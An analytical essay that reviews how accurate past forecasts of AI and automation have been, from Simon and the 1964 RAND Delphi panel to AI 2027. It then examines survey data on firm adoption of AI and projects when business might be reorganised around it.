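In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a person can do. This is one of the best-known failures in AI forecasting, and it was badly wrong about capability. By 1985, robots could weld car bodies, and programs could apply a few hundred rules of thumb to narrow problems such as choosing an antibiotic. Machines still cannot do all the work of a plumber. Simon was roughly right about jobs, however. He did not expect mass unemployment, because people would keep the work at which they had a relative advantage.

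### The RAND panel of 1964

RAND tried to make long-range forecasting more systematic. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Eighty-two people took part, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. One of the six panels dealt with automation.

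The table compares some of the automation panel's forecasts with what happened. Gordon and Helmer plotted most of the median dates on a chart, so the table's date ranges are based on each item's place in their list, which is in date order.

| Forecast | Median date | Outcome | What the panel misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers look up legal information | 1974–79 | The Lexis service opened in 1973 | Nothing |
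| Automation of offices and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–79 | Did not happen | Effect |
| Robots widely collect refuse, inspect sewers and do housework | 1979–90 | Still rare in 2026 | Capability and adoption |
| A machine scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | Not possible until the 2020s | Capability |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis in parts of some cities in the 2020s | Capability and adoption |

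The panel's worst forecasts were about jobs. Almost all its members thought automation would cause a very serious unemployment problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Gordon and Helmer wondered whether most people might become "economically useless". But the number of employed Americans grew by more than 40% between 1964 and 1979.

The Delphi rounds brought the experts' forecasts closer together but did not always make them more accurate. On questions that Gordon and Helmer repeated, the range covering the middle half of the answers typically shrank by three-eighths. After they clarified the IQ test question and asked it again, the range went from 1985–2025 to 1984–2000, which was less accurate because it no longer reached the 2020s.

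Gordon and Helmer thought that perhaps a majority of their study's questions were ambiguous, and they regretted asking for a specific date for things that would happen gradually. The question of when AI will have transformed business has the same problem.

Outside automation, the experts did well on oral contraceptives and artificial organs, but they wrongly expected a permanent lunar base by 1984. They also underestimated population growth, even though population changes slowly. They expected 8 billion people by 2100, but the world already had 7.8 billion by 2020 (Bauman, 2020, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*).

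Later experts made similar mistakes about factories. An international group of production engineers gave 1985 as the median date for full automation of complete manufacturing plants, according to *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (2020). This did not happen, and technical difficulty was only part of the reason. America already had industrial robots in the 1960s, but workers were plentiful and manufacturers did not want to pay for an unproven machine, according to The American Interest (2020). Kreling, in *Should we trust the oracle?*, went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that they had been too optimistic and that many had lost faith in the exercise.

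### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation (a probability above 70%), perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model that linked those labels to nine features of each job, such as how much originality or finger dexterity it needed, and applied the model to 702 occupations.

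In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do, and explicitly did not estimate how many jobs would disappear. Many people still think they were proved wrong because American employers had over 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) makes the same point about newer figures for "exposure" to AI. A lawyer is exposed if AI can do their research, but may simply become more productive.

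The estimate looks weaker as a forecast of capability. Frey and Osborne's model gave taxi drivers an 89% chance of automation and software developers only about 4%. In 2026, programming is one of the things AI does best, and almost every taxi still has a driver. The model depended on what experts in 2013 thought would be difficult to automate, and they did not foresee language models. The forecast's two decades run until 2033, so the 47% could still prove about right, although for a rather different set of jobs.

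### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He expected AI to read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Hamel and Zanini report that ten years later, the American College of Radiology described staff shortages as the profession's biggest challenge. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, the average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, and demand was growing fast. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton has admitted he was wrong about jobs.

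Hinton's forecast was about the doctors who interpret medical images, so some of the evidence people cite against it is irrelevant. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points to a shortage of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technicians operate the scanners.

Hinton was closer to right about what AI would be able to do. AI systems can now find abnormalities, measure tumours and move urgent scans to the front of the queue, and some write a preliminary interpretation (Wu, 2026, *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*). But Hinton treated reading scans as the whole job, and radiologists also resolve ambiguous findings, help plan treatment, talk to patients and take legal responsibility. If AI makes reading scans cheaper or faster, doctors may also order more of them, which would raise demand for the rest of the radiologist's work.

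An American doctor who started training in radiology in 2016 would have finished in about 2021. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, they would have lost five years' worth of new radiologists by then, and today's shortage would be much worse.

### Driverless cars

In 2016, Ford said its cars without steering wheels would carry paying passengers by 2021. General Motors planned to launch a driverless taxi service in 2019, and Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of this happened. Ford's self-driving venture closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. In March 2026, Tesla's service still operated only in Austin, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*.

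However, a robotaxi service did exist by Ford's date of 2021. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020. A 2016 forecast that robotaxis would be common by 2021 would still have been wrong by many years.

By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 American cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), though it covered only part of each (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14*, 2026). In October, it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026). When it raised $16 billion, Waymo (2026) announced that passengers had taken 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before.

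In February, Waymo (2026) also said it was on track for more than a million rides a week by the end of the year. InsideEVs reported 500,000 a week in March, twice as many as eleven months earlier, so Waymo needed to double again in about nine months. Growth in California, its biggest market, has been too slow for that. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a record of about 357,000 rides a week there in September, only 8% above the previous peak in April. California seems to have supplied roughly two-thirds of Waymo's rides in spring, which leaves about 170,000 a week for its other markets. Without further growth in California, those markets would have to reach nearly 650,000 a week for Waymo to get to a million. Waymo looks unlikely to do this by the end of the year, though a delay of a few months would be small for this industry.

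Hubbard's figures also show some of what slows adoption once cars can drive themselves. Waymo kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the summer, and rides fell. Nearly 48% of its miles in California that quarter had no passenger, perhaps because the fleet had grown faster than demand. Waymo staff helped remotely about four times per hundred rides. The company's cars covered 33.3 million miles in the state in three months, less than 0.05% of all miles driven there.

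The carmakers' first mistake was to underestimate how long it would take to make a car safe enough in unusual situations. Musk's forecast also assumed that a million self-driving cars would be on the road almost as soon as the technology worked. Waymo has had a working service for six years but has not yet had much effect on how Americans travel.

### Scoring forecasts by the hundred

Scoring a complete list of forecasts is fairer than choosing anecdotes, which can make any forecaster look foolish or wise. The best-known example uses *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, which listed 100 technical innovations as "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast independently on a scale from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction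 that had come true, a 2 meant a good one, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant a prediction that made the judges wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45% of the forecasts were judged correct. The four best-rated included pervasive business use of computers and cheap worldwide communication, while the four worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Around 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were judged correct. Albright attributed this to falling costs, which allow more people to experiment and contribute and so keep the trend going.

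The pass mark was strict. If seven judges gave a forecast 2 and the eighth gave it 3, the average was 2.125 and it failed. The scale also mixed two questions, whether a forecast was right and how impressive it was. A plain yes-or-no vote might well have given a higher figure than 45%.

Even so, Kahn and Wiener were overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers their probable meaning from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five, which is a probability between about 17% and 83%. Their confidence in the first hundred must therefore have been above 83%, or nearly twice the share that came true. Muehlhauser also notes that nobody asked other experts for their odds in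 1967, so it is hard to know how much skill even the correct forecasts required.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, found similar results for much older forecasts. Fewer than half of the American predictions in the study had come true or were in the process of coming true. Forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. Specialists did no better in their own fields than anyone else, and predictions that things would stay the same were right about as often as predictions of change.

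In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), Shannon Fye and colleagues compared forecasts that differed in method, subject, time horizon and other respects. Only method and time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately than expert judgement, although more of the events that experts predicted had happened. Forecasters were as likely to expect a technology too late as too early. The common belief that technologists are always too optimistic may partly reflect which forecasts people remember.

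### Which forecasts get scored

People remember Simon's forecast because it was so wrong. AGIRecord is an extreme case of this selection because it lists only failures, so it cannot show how often forecasters fail. Even a complete collection of AI forecasts would be biased in a less obvious way, because forecasts with earlier dates can be proved wrong sooner. Suppose that in 1965 ten researchers predicted human-level AI by 1985 and ten others predicted it for 2040. In 2026, the first ten are known to be wrong, and nobody can score the other ten yet. Until 2040, the record would make the field look far too optimistic, even if the other ten turn out to be right.

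Vague wording distorts the record in two ways. Albright's judges disagreed most about forecasts such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which a generous judge could count as correct in almost any decade. A forecaster can also avoid being marked wrong by saying afterwards that "automation" meant something narrower.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), the most influential study of AI forecasts, collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to 1950 and found that over a third of the forecasters put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Forecasters in the 1960s and in the 2000s seemed to favour the same distance. The usual explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to be exciting, but forecasters who choose it won't soon be proved wrong. A forecast made in 2026 for 2050 falls within the 15-to-25-year range.

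Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, found in 2016 that this conclusion came from a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column on how people reached their predictions as a record of who was an expert, and they accepted the correction. The clustering finding still held, but it has a selection problem. People who make public statements about AI tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys, so the collected predictions reflect who speaks publicly more than what researchers believe.

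Even if people have always said "twenty years", a new forecast of twenty-odd years could still be right. The pattern would make the forecast weak evidence, which is a reason to examine the arguments behind it rather than to expect a later date. The leaders of AI companies have also stopped saying "twenty years" and now give dates two or three years away.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Since about 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tests of knowledge and reasoning. That year the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. Their central forecast for the best MATH score a year later was about 13%, but the actual score was 50%. They underestimated progress again in a second forecasting contest.

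It is unclear which group did worst. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts underpredicted progress even more than the forecasters did, but Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters missed by the widest margin. They also report that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters had not. The public forecasts on the website Metaculus were among the best.

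In a larger contest in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate, weapons and other risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
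|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four of these questions wrong, so the table may record one large mistake rather than four. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, and so were not simply cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.6 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

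Two very crude methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the individual forecasters across the 38 questions. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. The median of the group's answers was much better than the individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The contest's results are little help in choosing whom to believe about 2050, because the people who were more accurate in the short run did not consistently hold any particular view about long-run risks. The next batch of questions, due in 2030, includes labour force participation in rich countries, so it will test a forecast about economic effects as well as forecasts about benchmarks.

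The surveys of AI researchers show the same change of mood. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey included researchers from more conferences, so the two groups were not quite alike. Nobody yet knows which dates are closer to the truth, but the 13-year shift in the task forecast shows that it was not precise to within a few years.

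### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake and expected progress to be faster than it was, though its error was smaller than Simon's. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, included many numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared them with events and calculated the pace of progress on each as a percentage of the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. On the same measure, Simon and Newell's chess forecast scores 26%, because they predicted 10 years and it took 39.

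The overall figure hides a wide spread:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached only 74.5%.
- The length of programming task that AI could complete grew 1.04 times as fast as in the group's central model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph it originally published, which contained an error.
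- OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, though they published all of them with the results. Their choice of average matters more, because they combined the predictions by category, while the mean of the individual predictions was already 75% in February and the median was 84%.

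In the scenario, AI goes from automating all programming to far surpassing people during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Either result would be remarkably close for a forecast of this kind. But the graded predictions concerned the first nine months, when AI was still mostly a programming assistant, so they do not test whether AI can take over research, as the group's dates assume.

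### Capability sooner, effect later?

Earlier forecasts include too many exceptions to support a general rule that AI will be able to do things sooner than people expect but that the effects will come later. Radiology fits this pattern fairly well, and so do the benchmark contests when combined with unemployment figures, which have hardly moved.

| Forecast | Capability | Adoption or effect |
|---|---|---|
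| Computer chess champion by 1968 | 29 years late | – |
| Machines able to do any work by 1985 | Still incomplete in 2026 | People kept their jobs, as Simon expected |
| Robotaxis by about 2020 | On time in one place, late elsewhere | Much later than carmakers expected |
| Use of the internet by manufacturers in the 1990s | – | Faster than expected |
| AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2025 | Mostly sooner than expected | – |
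| AI in 2025, in a survey of forecasters | Slightly later than expected in software | Revenue about twice the forecast |

The last row reverses the rule, because AI revenue grew faster than forecasters expected while performance on one test improved more slowly. In a survey reported by Lifland and Kokotajlo, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best model reached 81%. The same forecasters underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007) found in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* that forecasts for that industry had also erred in both directions. Systems for integrating factories disappointed in the 1980s, and the internet spread far faster in the 1990s than forecasters had expected.

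Since 2021, forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve at mental tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems. They have usually expected machines that work among people and traffic to arrive sooner than they did. Products that one person can start using alone, such as a web browser or a chatbot, can spread faster than expected. Forecasts of mass unemployment have failed most consistently. In 1964, experts thought it was about a decade away. But the machines of the past could do only some of people's work, so this record is weaker evidence about machines that could do nearly all of it.

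Gordon and Helmer's data provide a rough guide to how much weight a date 24 years ahead deserves. The middle half of their experts' answers typically ran from two-thirds to five-thirds of the time to the median date. For a median of 2050, that means 2042 to 2066. This range reflects disagreement among experts rather than their error, and the actual dates often fell outside the experts' range. A forecast centred on 2050 should therefore put more than a 50% chance on dates before 2042 or after 2066.

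## How quickly firms adopt a technology and reorganise around it

When AI transforms business depends on how fast firms adopt it and how fast they then reorganise their work around it. National statistics on adoption are now fairly good, and they show AI spreading several times faster than transformation by 2050 would require. Only a few survey questions cover reorganisation, so the history of earlier technologies is still useful evidence.

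### Two centuries of adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, across 166 countries and two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied a lot between technologies and countries, and was shorter for newer technologies.

Comin and Hobijn's figure of 45 years is the wait before a technology reached a country, not the time it then took to become common there. For AI that wait was close to zero, because people in most countries could use ChatGPT soon after its release in 2022. Counting 45 years from that release, which gives 2067, therefore doesn't estimate when AI will become common.

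*If Technology has Arrived Everywhere, why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) studied 25 major technologies and found that poor countries' delays in adopting them had moved closer to those of rich countries, while long-run levels of use had moved further apart. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that the gap in use between countries closed by about 4% a year for a typical technology. At that rate, more than a third of a gap that exists in 2026 would remain in 2050. Gaps closed three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones, so gaps in AI use may close faster than average.

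AI use already varies widely between countries. In 2025, 42% of Danish firms with at least ten staff used it, compared with 5.2% of Romanian ones, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. Firms in both countries could buy the same chatbots at much the same price. If "most firms" means most firms in the world, the date will depend more on much poorer countries than on Denmark.

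### Electric motors in American factories

American factory owners began using electric motors in the 1880s. Motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in 1899, but their share passed half around 1920 and reached 78% in 1929. These figures come from the economic historians Warren Devine (*From Shafts to Wires*, 1983) and Paul David (*The Dynamo and the Computer*, 1990). Motors had little effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s, when productivity growth rose by about five percentage points. David attributed roughly half of that rise to electric motors.

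The design of factory buildings was a major reason for the delay. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long iron shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts ran from the shaft to each machine. The whole shaft had to turn even if only one lathe was running. Long shafts wasted power through friction, so owners built factories with several storeys and placed machines according to how much power they needed.

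Most early buyers of electric motors replaced the steam engine with one large motor, or a few, and kept the shafts and belts. This saved energy but left the work as it was. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order workers used them, house them in single-storey buildings with overhead cranes, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

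Factory buildings last for decades, and owners had little reason to knock down sound ones. New factories could have the better layout from the start, but much of the improvement had to wait until old buildings wore out.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use this history to distinguish two kinds of gain. Light bulbs made workplaces safer and brighter, but they added nothing more to growth once everyone had them. The electric dynamo, which generated power for motors, led to new products and new ways of organising work, so its effect on growth lasted longer. Baily and colleagues think generative AI resembles the dynamo. However, a law firm that drafts its usual letters with a chatbot has so far changed little about how it works, like a factory that connected a new motor to its old shaft.

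### The productivity J-curve

A firm that is reorganising its work can look less productive than one that is not. Suppose a firm has 100 staff and sells 100 units a year. For two years, ten of the staff clean up the firm's data, retrain their colleagues and redesign its processes instead of making units, and sales fall to 90 a year. Statisticians record a 10% fall in output per worker, because they count the ten as workers but don't count the new processes as output.

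When the work is finished, all 100 people return to production and sell 115 units. The statisticians now record a 28% rise, from 90 to 115, although the firm is only 15% better off than under the old system. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described this pattern in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), whose title refers to the shape of the dip and rise on a graph. They estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would make American TFP at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than official statistics show.

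Because of the J-curve, poor productivity figures do not prove that AI is failing. But the figures would also be poor if firms were hardly using AI, and an economist who wants to defend a technology can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing number. The J-curve can explain poor figures only if many firms are putting a lot of staff time into reorganisation, and surveys give some idea of whether they are.

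### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys businesses with at least one employee. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% had used AI, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The share was 3.7% in September 2023, but part of the rise since then comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025, the bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services". It then asked about AI in any business function, and the share jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

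The bureau changed the question again in October 2026. An executive order required it to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026). The new wording seems to have made little difference. The share was 24.6% in the last survey before the change and 24.2% in the first after.

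Willison's charts also show the risk of reading too much into a few months of data. In September 2025, a widely shared chart appeared to show large companies giving up on AI, because the share of firms with at least 250 staff using it had fallen from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, the share in that group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own use of AI. A Federal Reserve note (2026) reports that more than 20% expected to be using it in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, 21.7% were. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December and May, 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months. The share using it in November was slightly above that range.

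European figures are higher, partly because most of them leave out firms with fewer than ten staff. Across the European Union, the share rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20% in 2025. There is no figure for the whole union in 2026 yet, but several countries have published theirs:

- In Denmark, the share rose from 42% to 59% in a year, according to B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026).
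- In Finland, it rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, and to 83% among firms with at least 100 staff, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).
- In Germany, it rose from 26% to 37%, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).
- In Latvia, it rose by 6.3 points to 18.5%, according to Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026).

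AI use rose fastest in the Netherlands, from 18% to 41% of firms with at least two staff, according to provisional figures in Telecompaper's *Dutch business AI use more than doubles to 41% in 2026* (2026). Programs that write text seem to account for much of the rise. The share of Dutch firms using them rose from 8% to 28%, according to CBS's *AI-gebruik bedrijven ruim verdubbeld, sterkste toename in mkb* (2026).

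### Why the measures differ so widely

Depending on the survey, anything from a quarter to more than three-quarters of American firms use AI. The table lists the main estimates.

| What was measured in the United States | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | November 2026 | 25% |
| The same, counting each business by its number of employees | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
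| Businesses with at least 250 staff that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 41% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Early 2026 | 43% |
| Customers of the payments company Ramp that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% |
| Firms that use AI, according to their senior executives | Early 2026 | 78% |

Firm size explains much of the spread in estimates of AI adoption. Suppose nine firms have five staff each and a tenth has 55. If only the large firm uses AI, and 20 of its staff use it, then 10% of firms use AI, 55% of people work for a firm that uses it, and 20% of workers use it themselves. Most American firms are tiny, so a count that weights firms equally mostly describes small businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment.

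Survey results also depend on who answers. A senior executive may count a pilot project in one department as adoption, while the owner of a small business may not know that the bookkeeper uses a chatbot. According to the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, 55% of employees said they used AI for work or education, but only 35% of firms with at least ten staff said they used it. Some workers may use AI without their employer's knowledge, and others may use it only for education.

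Commercial figures for AI adoption tend to be high because they come from unusual groups of firms. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September, but the data cover Ramp's customers, who are probably keener on new software than most. In a worldwide survey by McKinsey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

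The Census Bureau's figure best fits the test for wide use, because it covers all employers and a recent period. But only about 10% of the businesses the bureau contacted last winter replied, and those that didn't might use AI more or less than those that did.

### How deeply firms use it

Most firms that use AI do not use it extensively. In June 2026, the ONS asked British firms for the first time how extensively they used AI. Among firms with at least ten staff that used it, only 10% said they did so extensively. As 35% of firms used AI at all, about 3.5% were extensive users. The share of firms using AI had nearly tripled since late 2023, but the average number of AI technologies used by each of these firms, such as language models or image recognition, had risen only from 1.4 to 1.6.

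Similarly, Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Production and distribution, which are the main processes in many firms, were among the functions least likely to use it. Two-thirds of firms using AI did so only to help people with tasks, and 71% of those that had replaced some tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

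*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in America, Australia, Britain and Germany, found that they use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Among small and medium-sized British firms with AI, 86% said job roles had not changed in the past year, IT Brief UK reported. Telecompaper's *Over 4 in 10 European companies using AI* reports that 42% of smaller and mid-sized European firms use AI or software to manage staff, mostly in a limited and experimental way.

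The test for reorganised work is whether a firm's main process would lose half its output if AI disappeared for a week, and none of these surveys measures that. A firm could use AI extensively and still fail the test, so the share of British firms that would pass is probably below 3.5%. The surveys also suggest that few firms are in the dip of a J-curve, because although some may be putting a lot of effort into reorganisation, most have not begun.

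### A logistic curve for AI

The usual formula for an S-shaped spread, like the one in McKinsey's model, is the logistic curve:

p ÷ (1 − p) = [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)] × e^(kt)

Here p₀ is the share of firms using the technology at the start, p is the share after t years, and k is the growth constant. The left-hand side is the odds, or the number of users for each non-user. The odds grow by a fixed percentage each year, about 16% when k is 0.15.

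Suppose 20% of firms used AI in 2026 and 90% will use it in 2050. The odds of a firm using AI would rise from 0.25 (one user for every four non-users) to 9, a 36-fold increase in 24 years. If the odds grow at a constant rate k, then k = ln 36 ÷ 24, or about 0.15 a year. At that rate, adoption takes about 29 years to rise from 10% to 90%.

With the latest American figure of 25%, the odds start at one-third and have to grow 27-fold to reach 90% by 2050. That lowers k to 0.14 and lengthens the rise from 10% to 90% to 32 years. Electric motors spread through American factories at almost the same speed. They rose from about 5% of factory power in 1899 to 78% in 1929, which also gives a k of 0.14. So anyone who expects American firms to reach 90% AI use only in 2050 expects AI to spread as slowly as the electric motor did.

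AI has been spreading much faster than that. The table gives k for seven countries and the number of years from 2026 until 90% of firms would use AI if k did not change.

| Country | Earlier share | Share in 2026 | k | Years to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 18% (2025) | 41% | 1.15 | 2 |
| Denmark | 42% (2025) | 59% | 0.69 | 3 |
| Finland | 38% (2025) | 55% | 0.69 | 3 |
| Germany | 26% (2025) | 37% | 0.51 | 5 |
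| Britain | 12% (2023) | 35% | 0.50 | 6 |
| United States | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (October) | 0.50 | 7 |
| Latvia | 12.2% (2025) | 18.5% | 0.49 | 7 |

Most of these values are based on a single year's growth, and the Dutch value is unlikely to last. But even if the American value halved to 0.25, 90% of firms would be using AI by about 2040.

A ceiling below 90% is a more serious possibility. The logistic curve levels off at 100% of firms, but some firms never adopt a technology. After three decades of the web, 29% of the firms in Latvia's survey have no website. In Finland, 15% do not use cloud services. A small bricklaying firm may see no reason to use AI. But software companies are adding AI to the accounting and email programs that such firms already have, so some may start using it without deciding to.

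Reorganised work has a lower threshold than wide use, because it requires only a majority of firms, but the share of firms that have reached it so far is much smaller. The next table shows when half of firms would have rebuilt their main processes around AI. One column starts from 3.5%, the share of British firms that use AI extensively, and generously assumes that all of them have already done so. The other starts from 1%, which is a guess.

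| Growth constant | Half of firms, starting from 3.5% | Half of firms, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, the recent pace of AI use in America | 2033 | 2035 |
| 0.25 | 2039 | 2044 |
| 0.14, the pace of electric motors | 2050 | 2059 |
| 0.10 | 2059 | 2072 |

Nobody knows which row is right, because no statistics office has tracked extensive use for more than one survey. The share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion rose slightly between 2023 and 2024, which gives a k of about 0.10, but medicine is a cautious profession and the latest models had not yet been released.

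A logistic curve may also be the wrong way to describe how intensively firms use AI. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that technologies do not spread logistically when researchers measure how intensively people use them as well as whether they do. A firm can keep finding new uses for AI long after it buys its first subscription, so its use may never level off.

Firms in rich countries therefore seem likely to use AI widely well before 2050. The main uncertainty for business is when they will reorganise work around it. Around 2050 is a reasonable estimate if they reorganise as slowly as factories switched to electric motors, but too late if they move even twice as fast. Adoption curves cannot be used to date near-full automation, because that also depends on what machines will be able to do.

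### Productivity, jobs and pay in late 2026

National statistics show little sign so far that AI has raised productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, November 2026). That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. Productivity growth did not speed up during that year, although the share of firms using AI rose by almost half.

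In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is almost 0.5 percentage points a year, more than twice the peak in Penn Wharton's projection. It would be hard to detect in national figures, which often move by a point from one year to the next.

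There is some evidence of gains in Europe. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, found that AI adoption was associated with higher labour productivity between 2021 and 2025, most clearly for image recognition and process automation. The method controls for fixed differences, such as Denmark always having been richer than Bulgaria. It cannot rule out that growing productivity led firms to buy AI, and Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI.

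The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026) that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had gained 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from firms hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, and the institute suggests AI as a possible cause.

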